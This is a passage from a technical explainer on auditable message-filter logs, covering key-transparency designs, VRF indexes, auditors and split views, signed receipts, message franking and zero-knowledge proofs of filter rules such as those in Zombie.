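Len, Chase and colleagues (2024), in *OPTIKS*, remove the second tree. If Alice's current version is 3, the server proves that versions 1 to 3 are present and that (Alice, 4) is absent. Only one index could belong to (Alice, 4), so one proof of absence there shows that 3 is the latest version. Len and colleagues compare the designs for a directory with n records, e epochs, v versions of the key in question and k additions in an epoch:

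| Design | Tree nodes stored | Proofs for a lookup | Proofs for Alice to check an unchanged key | Nodes an auditor downloads per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONIKS | e·n | 1 | e | 1 |
| SEEMless | 2n | 3 | up to about v + log e | 2(k + k log n) |
| OPTIKS | n | v + 1 | 1 | k + k log n |

The figures are growth rates, not exact counts. OPTIKS also starts a new tree with a new secret key after each long period, such as a month, and copies in only the latest version of each user's key. The server can then delete older trees. Users must check at least once per period that the server copied their key correctly. Those who miss a period cannot detect false keys from that time once the server has deleted the data.

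Someone who steals a VRF key can compute the index of any name and see whether that name is in the tree. Changing to a new secret key limits the damage. Chen, Dodis and colleagues explain in *Rotatable Zero Knowledge Sets* why a directory cannot simply put new records in a second tree under the new key. A name could then have a record in either tree, so each lookup would need a proof of absence from the other one. With ten keys, each lookup would need nine such proofs.

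Chen and colleagues instead rebuild the whole tree under the new key and prove that each old position and its new position come from the same hidden name. If the old key is x and the new one is x', the name's element P gives

```
V  = P^x       Y  = g^x
V' = P^x'      Y' = g^x'

With w = x' / x:     V' = V^w     and     Y' = Y^w
```

The server uses another Chaum–Pedersen-style proof to show that a single w links both pairs, and it combines the proofs for all the records into one. Auditors can then match old leaves to new ones without learning the names. This requires two changes to the VRF in RFC 9381. P must not depend on the public key, and the index must be V itself, not its hash. Rotation takes work proportional to the size of the whole directory, and it cannot protect records the thief has already seen. The proof that privacy recovers also relies on an idealised model of the group,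 because attempts to complete it under weaker assumptions failed.

### A private index for each recipient and day

A filter's log can use a label made of the recipient and the date. On 4 December the filter decides on ten messages for Alice, including the one from her dentist. The operator makes a small Merkle tree of the ten entry commitments, with the root R, and places it in the log as follows:

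```
i    = first 32 bytes of VRF(Alice, 2026-12-04)
D    = H(r, Alice, 2026-12-04, R)        with a new salt r
leaf = H(i, D)
```

The operator does the same for every recipient and arranges the 10 million leaves in that day's prefix tree. It then appends the root of the prefix tree, with a timestamp, to a second tree that grows by one leaf a day. The signed root of this second tree covers the whole log.

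This arrangement hides how many messages each person received, because the public tree has one leaf per recipient rather than one per message. It also reduces the data published each day from 3.2 gigabytes, for 100 million separate entry commitments, to 640 megabytes, for ten million pairs of index and commitment. Since D contains Alice's name, the operator can no longer show one entry to everyone who received the same mailing.

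Because its labels are dated, the log doesn't need the version numbers or the tree of outdated records that the key directories use. A directory has to prove that a key is the latest one, but the record for 4 December never changes. If the operator reverses a decision after a complaint, it can add an entry on the day of the reversal.

Replacing a VRF key is also easier. Each date belongs to only one key, which the signed roots list in advance. If the operator changes keys every month, Alice checks a December label only against the December key and needs no proofs of absence from earlier trees. A thief with the December key could still test who received messages in December. Deleting old keys would reduce this risk, but the operator could then no longer produce proofs for earlier months.

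With daily records, Alice has to wait until the end of the day to check that morning's decisions. Hourly labels would shorten the wait but require 24 lookups a day.

### Alice's lookup

On 5 December, Alice's phone logs in and asks for her record of the previous day. The reply contains the following parts, assuming the log has been running for a year:

| Part of the reply | Size in bytes |
|---|---|
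| VRF proof for (Alice, 2026-12-04) | 80 |
| Her ten entry commitments | 320 |
| The salt r | 16 |
| About 25 hashes beside her path in the day's prefix tree | 800 |
| 9 hashes and a timestamp linking that day to the whole log | 296 |
| The signed root of the log | 104 |
| **Total** | **1,616** |

The phone first verifies the VRF proof with the operator's public key and obtains the index i. It hashes the ten entry commitments together to get R, then computes D and the leaf. It combines the leaf with the 25 hashes, using the bits of i to decide whether each hash goes on the left or the right. The result should equal the day's root, which the phone then links to the signed root of the log. In CONIKS, checking a path took 159 microseconds on a 2 GHz laptop and checking a signature took about 400, so the calculation should not burden a phone.

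To read the entries, the phone also needs their openings, which come to about 6 kilobytes for ten messages of 500 bytes. Most of that is message text, which the phone already has for the messages that passed the filter. If Alice had received nothing that day, the operator would send a proof of absence for her label instead.

If she shows this record to an ombudsman, the ombudsman learns her index for 4 December but cannot use it to find her record for any other day, because the VRF gives each date an unrelated index.

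A VRF only prevents an attacker from guessing without the operator's help. If the operator answered anyone's queries about anyone's label, an attacker could ask the operator instead. Operators of key directories have to answer queries about other people because senders need recipients' keys, and Yen (2026), in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, says that the messaging app Signal does not tie lookups to a user account. The operator of a filter's log should answer only the recipient or someone the recipient has authorised.

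The operator therefore learns which users check their records, and might cheat only those who never do. In Signal's system, the people who write to Alice also check her key from time to time, but in a filter's log only Alice looks at her record, so the app should run the check automatically for every user.

### Auditors and split views

The operator could make a tree only for Alice that passes all her checks. Her tree includes the withheld message, so she has no reason to object. The ombudsman receives a different tree, which doesn't show that the filter withheld it.

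Melara and colleagues propose that apps compare signed roots with auditors chosen at random. Suppose the operator shows one version to a fraction f of the auditors and another version to the rest. Alice and the ombudsman each ask k auditors. The probability that neither of them notices a difference is

```
f^k · (1 − f)^k  ≤  (1/4)^k
```

With five checks each, they have at least a 99.9% chance of discovering the split view. If a tenth of the auditors are helping the operator, the chance is still 99.7%.

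This calculation assumes a large pool of auditors, which existing services do not have. Signal, which launched its key directory on 11 August 2026, instead has its app require signatures from specific auditors. There are currently three, according to Trail of Bits, a security company that runs one of them. Cloudflare runs another and Signal runs the third. Each auditor follows the changes to the directory, rebuilds the tree and signs only one consistent history. Signal's own auditor offers little protection against Signal, but the app needs all three signatures, so one honest auditor is enough to expose a split view.

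Signal's app accepts a root if every auditor has signed the history it belongs to within the past seven days. A malicious server could therefore maintain a split view for up to a week before the app shows a warning.

For a key directory, someone could intercept messages during this week. People use a filter's log only after the filter has withheld a message, so the delay mainly postpones complaints. An ombudsman could refuse to rule on a day's record until the auditors have signed its root. Alice should keep the signed root she received in the meantime, as evidence in case the auditors later sign a different one. Three auditors' signatures and timestamps would add about 200 bytes to her lookup.

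Cloudflare also audits WhatsApp's key directory, in two stages that Meunier and Galicer describe in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*. For each epoch, WhatsApp sends the epoch number and the previous and current roots. Cloudflare checks that the numbers are consecutive and that it has not seen another root for that epoch, and then signs. Later, it downloads the changes and checks that WhatsApp constructed the new tree correctly. The first signature therefore rules out a second version but does not show that the tree is valid. In *Auditing Key Transparency*, Galicer, Meunier and Lewi mention using separate keys for the two checks, so that an app could tell which one the auditor has completed.

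In the same 2025 talk, they describe incidents in which this process stalled. WhatsApp's directory was supposed to publish a new root every 30 seconds. When publication failed, updates accumulated, and the proofs that Cloudflare had to check grew to six times their previous size, more than it had provisioned for. Cloudflare later resumed signing, and neither the directory nor the auditor was corrupted. But during such a gap, an app that sees no recent signature cannot tell whether the cause is a technical fault or a split view.

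A daily log of filter decisions would give auditors a steadier workload. Each day's tree has about the same number of leaves, and the auditor can build it without keeping earlier trees. The auditor downloads 640 megabytes and computes roughly 25 million hashes, which takes several seconds on one core. The auditor also checks that no index occurs twice and that the operator has only added to the list of daily roots.

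Auditors see indexes and commitments, not the contents of records, so they cannot tell whether Alice's record is accurate, or even whether a leaf belongs to a real person. Only Alice can notice an error in her record. Yen notes that Signal's auditors would likewise accept a false key if the server added it to the tree correctly.

### The draft internet standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a common protocol for key directories. McMillion and Linker published the sixth revision of the working-group draft on 2 November 2026. It is intended for the standards track and expires on 6 May 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Signal based its system on an earlier draft and made its own changes.

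The draft combines a prefix tree with a log of its successive roots. It applies the VRF to a label and a version number, so a filter's operator could put the recipient and date in the label and leave the version at zero. Each log sets a maximum time that an auditor may lag behind, and can set a maximum lifetime after which it may delete old data.

Besides relying on auditors, the draft lets users detect split views themselves. They can fetch recent roots through an anonymous connection, or exchange them directly, and compare them with the roots they received through their normal accounts. If the operator does not know who is asking, it cannot reliably send that person the version it made for them. This would be a useful addition to a filter's log, because Alice has to log in to see her own record but can fetch the public roots anonymously.

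## Detecting messages that were filtered but never logged

Alice's checks all start from the record the operator wrote for her. If ten messages arrived for her on 4 December and the operator logged nine, the VRF proof, the path to the root and the auditors' signatures would still be valid. They would also be valid if the operator committed to a text the sender never wrote. Hicks notes that once a log's cryptography is sound, the remaining threat is that a dishonest operator controls what enters it.

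Key directories largely avoid this problem because people know their own keys, but Alice's phone has no record to check against the log when a message never reached it. The evidence has to come from a source that doesn't depend on the operator, such as the message's sender or another server that handled it.

### Logging arrivals before decisions

One partial remedy is to log each message before the filter reads it. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, proposes this for AI systems that refuse to generate content. The system must record every request before evaluating it, and later record exactly one outcome. For a message filter, the totals would have to satisfy

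```
arrivals = passed + withheld + errors
```

A recorded arrival with no recorded outcome then shows that something happened to the message. An operator could still label suppressed messages as errors, so they would need to explain an unusually high error count.

The totals also balance if the operator deletes an arrival together with its outcome. Detecting that requires a commitment to the full set of records, such as a batch with a fixed count. Kamimura acknowledges that the format cannot reveal a request that the system never logged. Outsiders also cannot check the order of events, since the operator could read a message before deciding whether to log its arrival. The draft lists no known implementations by outside organisations.

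### Signed receipts

A receipt gives the sender evidence that the operator accepted a message. When the dentist's server hands over the message, the operator commits to the text and signs a promise to log it:

```
receipt = Sign(C5, Alice, "2026-12-04 09:12:31",
               "entry due in the record for 2026-12-04")
```

C5 is the commitment to the message text. The operator also sends the salt r5 so that the dentist's server can check that C5 commits to the right text. The log entry must reuse C5, because if the operator chose a new salt for the entry, nobody could match the entry to the receipt without opening the new commitment.

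Melara and colleagues use such promises in CONIKS so that people can start using a new key immediately. The server signs a temporary binding, which contains the latest signed root, the user's index and the new key, and the user's app checks that the key appears in the next epoch. Similarly, the specification *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) requires a log to return a signed timestamp as soon as it accepts a certificate, and to add the certificate within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay. If the log cannot prove that it included the certificate after that period, the signed timestamp is evidence that it broke its promise.

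This works in a filter's log only if at least one sender keeps the receipt and comes forward. But a company that sends a million newsletters may not care whether one is missing from the log.

Certificate Transparency also has a means of enforcement that message filters lack. Browsers reject certificates without a signed timestamp, so websites have a strong reason to obtain one. Recipients can't reject a withheld message for lacking a receipt, because the message never reaches them. The sender's app would have to enforce logging by marking a message as unsent until a receipt arrives.

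Email already has an unsigned version of this step. *Reliable Mail Receipt*, in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia, reproduces the internet mail rule that a server answering "250 OK" accepts responsibility for delivering or relaying the message. Signing that answer would give the sender evidence to show others. The operator should issue the same kind of receipt for every message it accepts, whatever the filter decides, so that spammers can't use receipts to learn the filter's decisions.

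The dentist should not be able to look up the entry directly, because an inclusion proof would pass through Alice's daily record, revealing her index for that day and hinting at how many messages she received. It is safer for the dentist to give the receipt to Alice or to an ombudsman acting for her.

The rules must also define a broken promise precisely. In May 2026, Ayer reported in *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature* that timestamps in a certificate log implied a missed deadline. The log's operator said that it had never returned receipts for those entries. Ayer argued that the operator's signature on a root covering the entries was sufficient evidence, because outsiders would rarely obtain the receipts if an operator were colluding with someone. The rules for a filter's log could settle this in advance by treating a signed root as confirmation of the arrival times in the entries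 it covers.

The operator can avoid deadlines by adding the entry before issuing the receipt. In the discussion of DeBlasio's *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (2025), Luke Valenta pointed out that a newer type of certificate log encourages this by including the entry's position in the receipt. A filter's log with daily records cannot do exactly the same, because Alice's tree for the day is unfinished until midnight.

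### Numbering each recipient's messages

The operator can also number Alice's messages and link them in a hash chain:

```
h(n) = H(h(n−1), n, C(n))
```

Here C(n) is the commitment for Alice's nth entry. If her record for 3 December ended at number 3,200, her record for 4 December must start at 3,201. The operator commits to the new record's last number and last hash along with its other contents. If each of Alice's entries had its own place in the log, the operator could instead prove that the next number was absent, as OPTIKS does for key versions.

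Each delivered message carries its number, so Alice's phone can detect which numbers are missing. If it receives 3,207 and 3,209 but not 3,208, the log must contain an entry for withheld message 3,208. The operator cannot later remove that entry without leaving a gap or changing the hashes after it.

This protects only messages that the operator has numbered. If the operator discards the landlord's message on arrival and gives the next number to a message from someone else, the sequence has no gap. The operator therefore has to be honest when a message arrives, unless each receipt includes the message's number. Two receipts with the same number for Alice would then prove misconduct.

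Senders should not see the number itself, because anyone who wrote to Alice twice could subtract one number from the other and learn how many messages she received in between. The receipt can contain a commitment to the number, which Alice can open in a dispute.

### Checking against the phone

Every day, Alice's phone can compare the messages it received with the log entries marked "pass". This comparison detects a delivered message with no entry, an entry whose text differs from what arrived, and a message the operator recorded as passed but never delivered. It does not detect a message that is missing from both the phone and the log.

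This check doesn't require senders or outside servers to cooperate, but Alice has to trust her app. An operator that wrote the app could leave out the check or hide the result, so independent developers should be able to inspect the app or write their own. The app also has to account for messages that Alice deleted or received on another device.

### Counts from an independent server

Another organisation could run the server that receives messages before they reach the filter. At the end of the day, it would send Alice a signed count of the messages it forwarded for her. If the count is ten and her record has nine entries, one is missing.

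A count does not identify the missing message, so the server could also choose each message's salt, compute C5, and pass both to the operator with the message. Alice would receive the ten commitments from the server, 320 bytes in total, and compare them with those in her record. This comparison would show which one is missing without revealing any text to her phone. It would also stop the operator from logging a false text, since the server would have computed the commitment from the true one.

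The method works only if the server does not collude with the operator, so it would offer little protection if the two were departments of the same company. It also lets a second organisation see who writes to Alice. The server and the operator must agree on what counts as an arrival, because mail servers refuse some messages during the connection.

### Test messages

Auditors can open ordinary accounts, send messages between them, and check whether each message has a correct log entry. Since they control both ends, they know what the log should contain for these messages. Unlike a random audit of existing entries, this test can detect missing entries.

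Suppose the operator leaves a fraction p of withheld messages out of the log at random. If the filter withholds n of the auditors' test messages, the chance that at least one of them is missing from the log is

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If the operator omits one in every 100 withheld messages from the log, auditors have a 95% chance of finding an omission with 300 tests. If it omits one in a million, which is five a day in the running example, they need about 3 million tests for the same chance. An operator that suppresses only messages from one dentist would probably never be caught this way.

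The auditors must be honest, and the operator must be unable to recognise their messages. The operator could easily spot new accounts that exchange unusual messages and log those messages perfectly. Ayer raises a similar concern about certificate logs, where a colluding log operator could give ordinary submitters different receipts from the ones it gives its partner. Volunteers who agree to report on some of their normal messages would be harder to identify. If the auditors also collect receipts, they can prove an omission to others, who would otherwise have to trust the auditors' claim that they sent the message.

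### Alice's missing tenth message

Suppose ten people write to Alice on 4 December. Her landlord's message at 14:20 warns that the water will be off on Saturday. Afterwards the evidence looks like this:

| Messages | Alice's phone | Her record in the log | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary messages | Received | Eight entries marked "pass" | None needed |
| The dentist's message | Not received | One entry marked "withhold" | None needed to find the entry |
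| The landlord's message | Not received | No entry | The landlord's receipt |

Alice's phone finds nothing wrong, because the eight messages match and the log accounts for the dentist's. She learns of the tenth only when the landlord telephones to ask why she has not replied. He forwards his receipt to an ombudsman, and Alice supplies her record for the day. The ombudsman then takes these steps:

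1. Check the operator's signature on the receipt, and that the entry was due in the record for 4 December.
2. Verify the VRF proof for Alice and that date. Because of the VRF's uniqueness, the operator cannot claim that the entry is in another record for her under the same label.
3. Take the five field commitments for each of the nine entries, hash them into the entry commitments, and follow the path to the signed root.
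4. Compare the nine message commitments with C5 in the receipt. None of them matches.

The ombudsman now has proof that the operator accepted a message for Alice and failed to log it. The evidence is about 3 kilobytes and reveals neither the landlord's message nor the other nine. It does not show whether the operator acted deliberately or lost the message in a crash.

The landlord's telephone call also matters because, if he could reach Alice only through the filtered service, the operator could withhold his question about the missing message too. Melara and colleagues likewise assume that users can communicate in some way that their provider cannot reliably block, because otherwise users could not warn anyone about a dishonest server.

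### When only the operator saw the message

Suppose the landlord has no receipt, no other server handled the message, and the operator deleted it on arrival. The log, including every hash and signature, would be the same if the landlord had never written, so no calculation on it can show whether he did. The landlord can show the message on his phone, but he could have typed it after the dispute began.

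Zero-knowledge proofs do not help detect these messages, because they can only establish facts about messages the operator includes in the log. Trusted hardware could show that the operator ran a program that logs everything it receives, but the operator could discard a message before the program receives it. Kamimura makes the same point about hardware attestation for AI requests.

An operator that wants outsiders to believe its log is complete therefore has to give up sole control over message intake, either by issuing receipts or by letting someone else receive the messages first. If it does neither, people can complain but cannot prove that the log omits a message.

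### Tying an entry to the text that was sent

For email, a signature from the sender's domain can show that the operator logged the true text. In the widely used DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) system, the sending domain signs a message and publishes the key for checking the signature in the domain name system. If the operator includes this signature in the opening of the dentist's entry, Alice's app can verify that the dentist's domain signed the logged text. The operator cannot create such a signature for a text it invented unless the domain helps.

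The signature in the original version does not cover the address to which a server actually delivers the message, so spammers can send one validly signed message to thousands of people. A dishonest operator could similarly take a newsletter that the dentist signed for someone else and log it in place of Alice's appointment message.

A proposed replacement, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), would prevent this by including the delivery addresses and a timestamp in the signed data. Servers that alter a message, such as a mailing list that adds a footer, normally record how to undo the change so that recipients can still verify the original. The proposal was still a working-group draft on 1 November 2026.

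The operator could still log a false text and claim that the message arrived unsigned. This would look suspicious if all the dentist's other messages were signed, but it would not prove that the text was false.

DKIM signatures do not reveal omissions either. In the new version, each server that forwards a message adds its own signature, but an operator that deletes the message also deletes the signatures attached to it. Receipts are useful because they go back to the sender. The draft of the new version lets senders request feedback, such as whether the recipient's side treated a message as spam, but it does not define what the feedback should contain or where it should go.

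#### Message franking in encrypted services

End-to-end encryption normally prevents a messaging platform from reading messages. A filter could still work if Alice authorises a separate company to decrypt her messages and screen them. Message franking, which platforms use to verify abuse reports, can then show what the sender wrote. Tyagi, Grubbs and colleagues (2019), in *Asymmetric Message Franking*, describe the ordinary version, which would apply to the dentist's message as follows:

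1. The dentist's app encrypts the message with a key k, using a method that also commits to the text.
2. The platform confirms the dentist's identity and records the sender, the recipient and the encrypted message.
3. In a dispute, someone gives k to the moderator, who decrypts the recorded message and sees what the dentist sent.

Normally the recipient uses this evidence to report an abusive sender. Here Alice would use it against the filter company, by having an ombudsman compare the decrypted text with the log entry. The platform's record is also an independent account of what arrived, so it can reveal a missing log entry as well as a false one.

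The platform must be honest and independent of the filter company. But Gregoire, Schell and Eskandarian (2026) explain in *Third-Party Moderation of Abuse Reports for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging with Multiple Moderators* that the franking system in WhatsApp and Messenger assumes that the platform is also the moderator. That assumption is reasonable when a platform wants to verify a report about one of its users, but unsuitable when the complaint is about the platform's own filter.

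Tyagi and colleagues separate the two roles with a special signature that only the recipient and a chosen moderator can verify. With an ombudsman as the moderator, the dentist's app and the two people checking would compute

```
Dentist:    s = Sign(dentist's secret key, Alice's public key,
                     ombudsman's public key, message)

Alice:      Verify(dentist's public key, Alice's secret key,
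                   ombudsman's public key, message, s)

Ombudsman:  Judge(dentist's public key, Alice's public key,
                  ombudsman's secret key, message, s)
```

If Alice's check succeeds, the ombudsman's will too, so the dentist cannot later escape responsibility for a message sent to her. Alice cannot make the ombudsman accept a message that the dentist did not send. The signature proves nothing to the public, because anyone can forge one that looks genuine to people without the right secret keys. DKIM lacks this protection, so anyone who obtains a signed email can prove which domain signed it. Tyagi and colleagues report signatures under 500 bytes and operations that take less than 10 milliseconds.

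Two designs from 2026 extend this idea. Gregoire, Schell and Eskandarian let users choose among several approved moderators, and one of their schemes puts no more load on the user's device than the deployed system, although the server has to do more work. *Abuse Reporting and Enforcement for Third-Party Moderators in Private Messaging* (Gregoire, Keegan and Eskandarian, 2026) lets moderators enforce their decisions without involving the platform, and reduces the moderator's computation for verifying a report by a factor of six and its communication by a factor of seven. For complaints about a filter, the reduction in verification work is more useful than the enforcement, which acts against abusive users. An ombudsman would have to be in place before the dispute, because in the 2019 design the sender's app needs the moderator's public key when it signs the message.

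### What Alice should be able to open

Alice may have turned on the filter to avoid threats from a former partner. If her phone displays every withheld message when it checks the log, she will still see the threats. Someone who has lost money to scams could read a withheld scam message and respond to it. But if Alice can never read withheld messages, she cannot tell whether the filter is stopping the right ones.

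Because each field has its own commitment, she can open an entry in stages. Her phone can check the decision, rule and time automatically, using C5 without opening it. It might then show only "3 messages withheld this week, 2 as suspected scams". The reason should be a fixed sentence for each rule and should not quote the message. Kamimura recommends the same for records of AI refusals, to keep harmful content out of the log.

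If the log records the sender, the app should reveal the sender's identity in a separate step. Seeing "your dentist" would prompt Alice to look further, but a harasser can put a threat in a display name. The app could show the names of people in her contacts and describe everyone else as an unknown sender until she asks for more. It should hide the names of contacts she has blocked, since a name alone may be distressing.

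Alice should be able to get the full text too, after a clear warning and with links and attachments disabled. She could also ask a friend or the ombudsman to read it first. She should control the delay and the warning, because an operator with the power to refuse could hide its worst mistakes by calling the messages harmful. Hicks, citing Taylor and Kelsey, identifies suppressing people's access to information about themselves as one of two general threats to transparency.

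European data protection law gives people a right to request a copy of their personal data, which may cover some of these fields. Hicks notes that impostors have abused this right to obtain other people's information. The operator should therefore confirm Alice's identity before releasing a withheld message, especially if the person she is avoiding might have access to her phone.

The operator has to keep withheld texts long enough for these requests to be possible. At 5 million messages of 500 bytes a day, keeping them for 30 days takes 75 gigabytes. After that, the operator can delete each text and its salt while leaving the commitment in the log. Alice could still prove that the operator withheld a message and which rule it cited, but she could no longer get the text from the operator.

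## Zero-knowledge proofs for rule-based filters

So far, an ombudsman has had to read the dentist's message to check whether rule 17 matched it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator can show that the rule matched without revealing the text. The Chaum–Pedersen proofs used earlier are zero-knowledge proofs of narrow facts, such as that two commitments contain the same identity. General proof systems work for any computation that a programmer can write as a list of equations, including a filter's rules.

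For one decision, the operator proves the following statement:

```
Public:   policy P, commitment C, decision d
Secret:   message m, salt r      (the witness)

Claim:    C = H(r, m)   and   P(m) = d
```

This version makes the decision public. In Alice's entry the decision has its own commitment, C2, so the operator can instead prove that C2 contains the result of applying P to the message in C5. Someone who checks that proof learns that the operator followed its policy, but not whether it withheld the message.

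### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

A proof system is complete if an honest prover with a valid witness can always convince the verifier. It is sound if nobody with realistic computing power can convince the verifier of a false statement, except with negligible probability.

Soundness alone is too weak for a statement about commitments, because it guarantees only that a suitable opening exists. A Pedersen commitment has an opening to every possible message, so some m and r always open it with P(m) = d, whatever the operator logged. The same is almost certainly true of a salted hash, because there are vastly more 500-byte messages than 32-byte hashes. Nobody can find these other openings, but because they exist, proving that there is an opening with P(m) = d shows nothing about the logged message.

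The proof must show that the operator knows an opening. This property, called knowledge soundness, requires an extractor, a procedure that could recover the witness from any successful prover by rerunning it from the same point with different challenges. In the Chaum–Pedersen proof, two responses z and z' to challenges d and d' give m = (z − z') / (d − d'). Since the commitment is binding, an operator that knows one opening cannot know another with a different message.

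Zero knowledge means that a simulator with only the public information can produce proofs that look just like real ones. A real proof therefore reveals nothing about the witness that someone could not have computed without it. The simulator needs some advantage over a real prover, since otherwise a prover could forge proofs the same way. In the Chaum–Pedersen case, the simulator chooses the challenge first and calculates the other values to fit. A real prover cannot do this because the challenge is a hash of those values.

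The public part of the statement can still reveal something about the message. If rule 17 detects shortened links and the operator publishes a proof that the rule matched, everyone learns that the message contained a shortened link.

### Turning rule 17 into equations

Most proof systems of this kind require a circuit in which every constraint sets the product of two sums equal to a third sum. Each term in a sum is a variable multiplied by a fixed number, and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime.

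Rule 17 withholds messages that contain a shortened link and come from someone outside the recipient's contacts. To keep the example small, suppose that each message has one link, that every domain has a number L, and that the only link shortener is number 9. Let x = L − 9, and let c be 1 if the sender is in the recipient's contacts and 0 if not. Three constraints express the rule:

```
y · x = 0
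w · x = 1 − y
y · (1 − c) = d
```

The first two are a standard test called EQUALS-ZERO, which Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues (2024), in *Zombie*, use throughout their system for filtering encrypted traffic. They force y to be 1 if x is 0, and 0 otherwise. When x is 0, the second equation becomes 0 = 1 − y. When x is any other number, the first equation requires y = 0, and the prover satisfies the second by setting the extra variable w to 1/x. Modulo 23, two messages from strangers give these values:

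| Variable | The dentist's message | A message that links to domain 12 |
|---|---|---|
| x = L − 9 | 0 | 3 |
| y (the link is shortened) | 1 | 0 |
| w | any number | 8, because 3 · 8 = 24 = 1 |
| c (the sender is a contact) | 0 | 0 |
| d (withhold) | 1 | 0 |

If the operator claimed that the second message matched, it would have to set y to 1, and the first equation would give 3 instead of 0.

If a programmer left out the second equation, the operator could set y to 0 for every message and "prove" that no link was ever shortened. The proof would be valid because it shows only that the values satisfy the equations in the circuit. Auditors therefore need to check that the circuit matches the published rules, for example by compiling the rules themselves.

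The operator could also lie about c. To prevent this, the circuit must compute c from a contact list that the operator cannot change, such as one that Alice's phone has committed to.

Circuits have no loops, branches or ordinary memory, so a compiler has to write out every loop for the largest number of repetitions and include both outcomes of every "if". A proof about a 20-byte message therefore takes as much computation as one about the longest message the circuit accepts.

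### Checking thousands of equations at once

Zhang and colleagues use a proof system called Spartan. The prover commits to the values of all the variables and combines the constraints into one polynomial, which is zero everywhere if every constraint holds. The verifier then tests the polynomial at a random point. This catches a cheating prover because a polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero at very few points. For example, such a polynomial with one variable and degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros among about 2^255 possible values.

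The verifier cannot evaluate the polynomial directly because some of its coefficients come from the witness, so the prover supplies the result through a series of smaller steps that the verifier can check. To avoid a live exchange, the prover derives the random values by hashing the proof so far, as in the Chaum–Pedersen proof. Additional random masks keep the intermediate values from revealing the witness.

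### Zero-knowledge middleboxes

Much of the work on proving filter rules was developed for middleboxes rather than for logs of personal messages. A middlebox is a device that inspects network traffic, such as the filter that American schools use to meet their legal duty to block adult content. Many of these filters read domain name system (DNS) queries, in which a browser asks for the address of a website. APNIC's *Unpacking zero-knowledge middleboxes* (2022) explains that encrypting these queries protects users but also stops the network from filtering domains or scanning for malware.

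In *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, 2022), the user's device proves that each encrypted query complies with the network's rules. The middlebox forwards a query only if the proof is valid, and the site the user asked for stays hidden from the middlebox.

The circuit decrypts the query inside the proof. The encryption in TLS 1.3, the standard protocol for secure web connections, lets a user construct a single ciphertext that decrypts to two different texts under two different keys, so a device could send one query and prove something about another. To prevent this, the circuit derives the right key from the messages that set up the connection. The full derivation took 7.5 million constraints and 94 seconds. A shortcut that reuses a check value from the server reduced this to 1.1 million constraints and 16.5 seconds. The device does this once per connection and gives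 the middlebox a hash of the key, so later proofs only have to show that they use the same key.

**Extracting the relevant field.** For a DNS query sent directly over TLS, the domain name starts at a fixed position. In a web request, the circuit may first have to find the end of a line. Grubbs and colleagues make the circuit find the first line ending itself, because a user who could choose any line ending might hide the text targeted by the rule further down in the request. A filter's operator could cheat similarly if the circuit let it choose which of a message's links to examine.

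To check the policy, the tests used a list of 2 million blocked domains, sorted and placed in a Merkle tree. The device proves that a domain is not on the list by showing two neighbouring entries that the domain would fall between. It spells the domains backwards so that a blocked site and its subdomains sort together. The whole check takes 40,000 constraints. A filter could use the same method to prove that the dentist is not in Alice's contacts, using a Merkle tree of her contacts whose root her phone has signed.

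A proof for one DNS query took about 3 seconds to create on an eight-core server. It was 128 bytes long and took less than 5 milliseconds to check. These short proofs come from Groth16, a proof system that needs a trusted setup for each circuit. Anyone who keeps the secret numbers from the setup can forge proofs. With a middlebox, the network can safely run the setup, because forged proofs would deceive the network itself. In a message log, the operator is the prover, so independent organisations would have to run the setup and repeat it whenever a rule change altered the circuit.

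### Faster proofs in Zombie

Zhang and colleagues' Zombie improves on this design and avoids the trusted setup by using Spartan. The proofs are larger and take longer to check, but the user's device can create them much faster:

| For one 255-byte DNS query | Grubbs and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Proof system | Groth16 | Spartan |
| Trusted setup | Yes | No |
| Constraints | 195,000 | 128,702 |
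| Time to create a proof | About 3 seconds | 0.37 seconds |
| Time to check it | Less than 5 ms | 40 ms |
| Size of the proof | 128 bytes | 30 KB |

Part of the speed difference is due to hardware. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the older design would take 1.2 seconds on their 16-core machine.

The device can also do part of the proving before the user makes a query. TLS 1.3 can encrypt a message by combining it with a keystream, a sequence of random-looking bytes that depends on the key but not on the message. The device can therefore compute the keystream in advance, commit to it, and prove that it did so correctly, which leaves only a smaller proof to generate after the query. Generating the keystream accounts for nearly two-thirds of the constraints, so this precomputation reduces the delay per query from about 400 to about 250 milliseconds, compared with about 20 milliseconds for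 an ordinary DNS request.

If the network can tolerate an occasional forbidden query, the middlebox can remove the delay by forwarding queries immediately and checking the proofs later. A user whose proof is invalid or late will already have received an answer, but the network can then block that user.

Batching speeds up verification. The verifier's slowest step depends on the circuit and the random values but not on the query, so the verifier can do it once for all proofs that share those random values. On one processor thread, checking takes 121 milliseconds per batch plus 38 milliseconds per proof. With batches of 64, the middlebox handled 380 packets of 255 bytes per second, almost five times as many as without batching. Zhang and colleagues consider this too slow for checking every packet on a network, though it could suit DNS queries or searches. This rate is also only about a third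 of the 1,157 messages per second that the service in the running example receives.

### Searching text for patterns

Many filter rules match words or patterns, often written as regular expressions. For example, `[0-9]a[0-9]` matches a digit followed by the letter "a" and another digit. Ordinary software converts such expressions into large tables that make searching fast. In a circuit, each table entry would add constraints, so Zhang and colleagues use other methods.

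Suppose rule 17 looks for the text "sho.rt/", which has seven characters. Comparing them one by one takes about 21 constraints at each position in the message, or roughly 10,500 for 500 bytes. Zombie instead treats both pieces of text as numbers in base 256 and subtracts one from the other:

```
x = (t1 − s1) + 256·(t2 − s2) + 256²·(t3 − s3) + ...
```

Here t1, t2 and so on are the characters in the message, and s1, s2 and so on are the characters in the rule. The difference x is zero only if all seven match. A single EQUALS-ZERO test is therefore enough, which reduces the number of constraints to two per position, or about 1,000 for the message. The modulus in Zombie is large enough to pack up to 31 characters into one such number.

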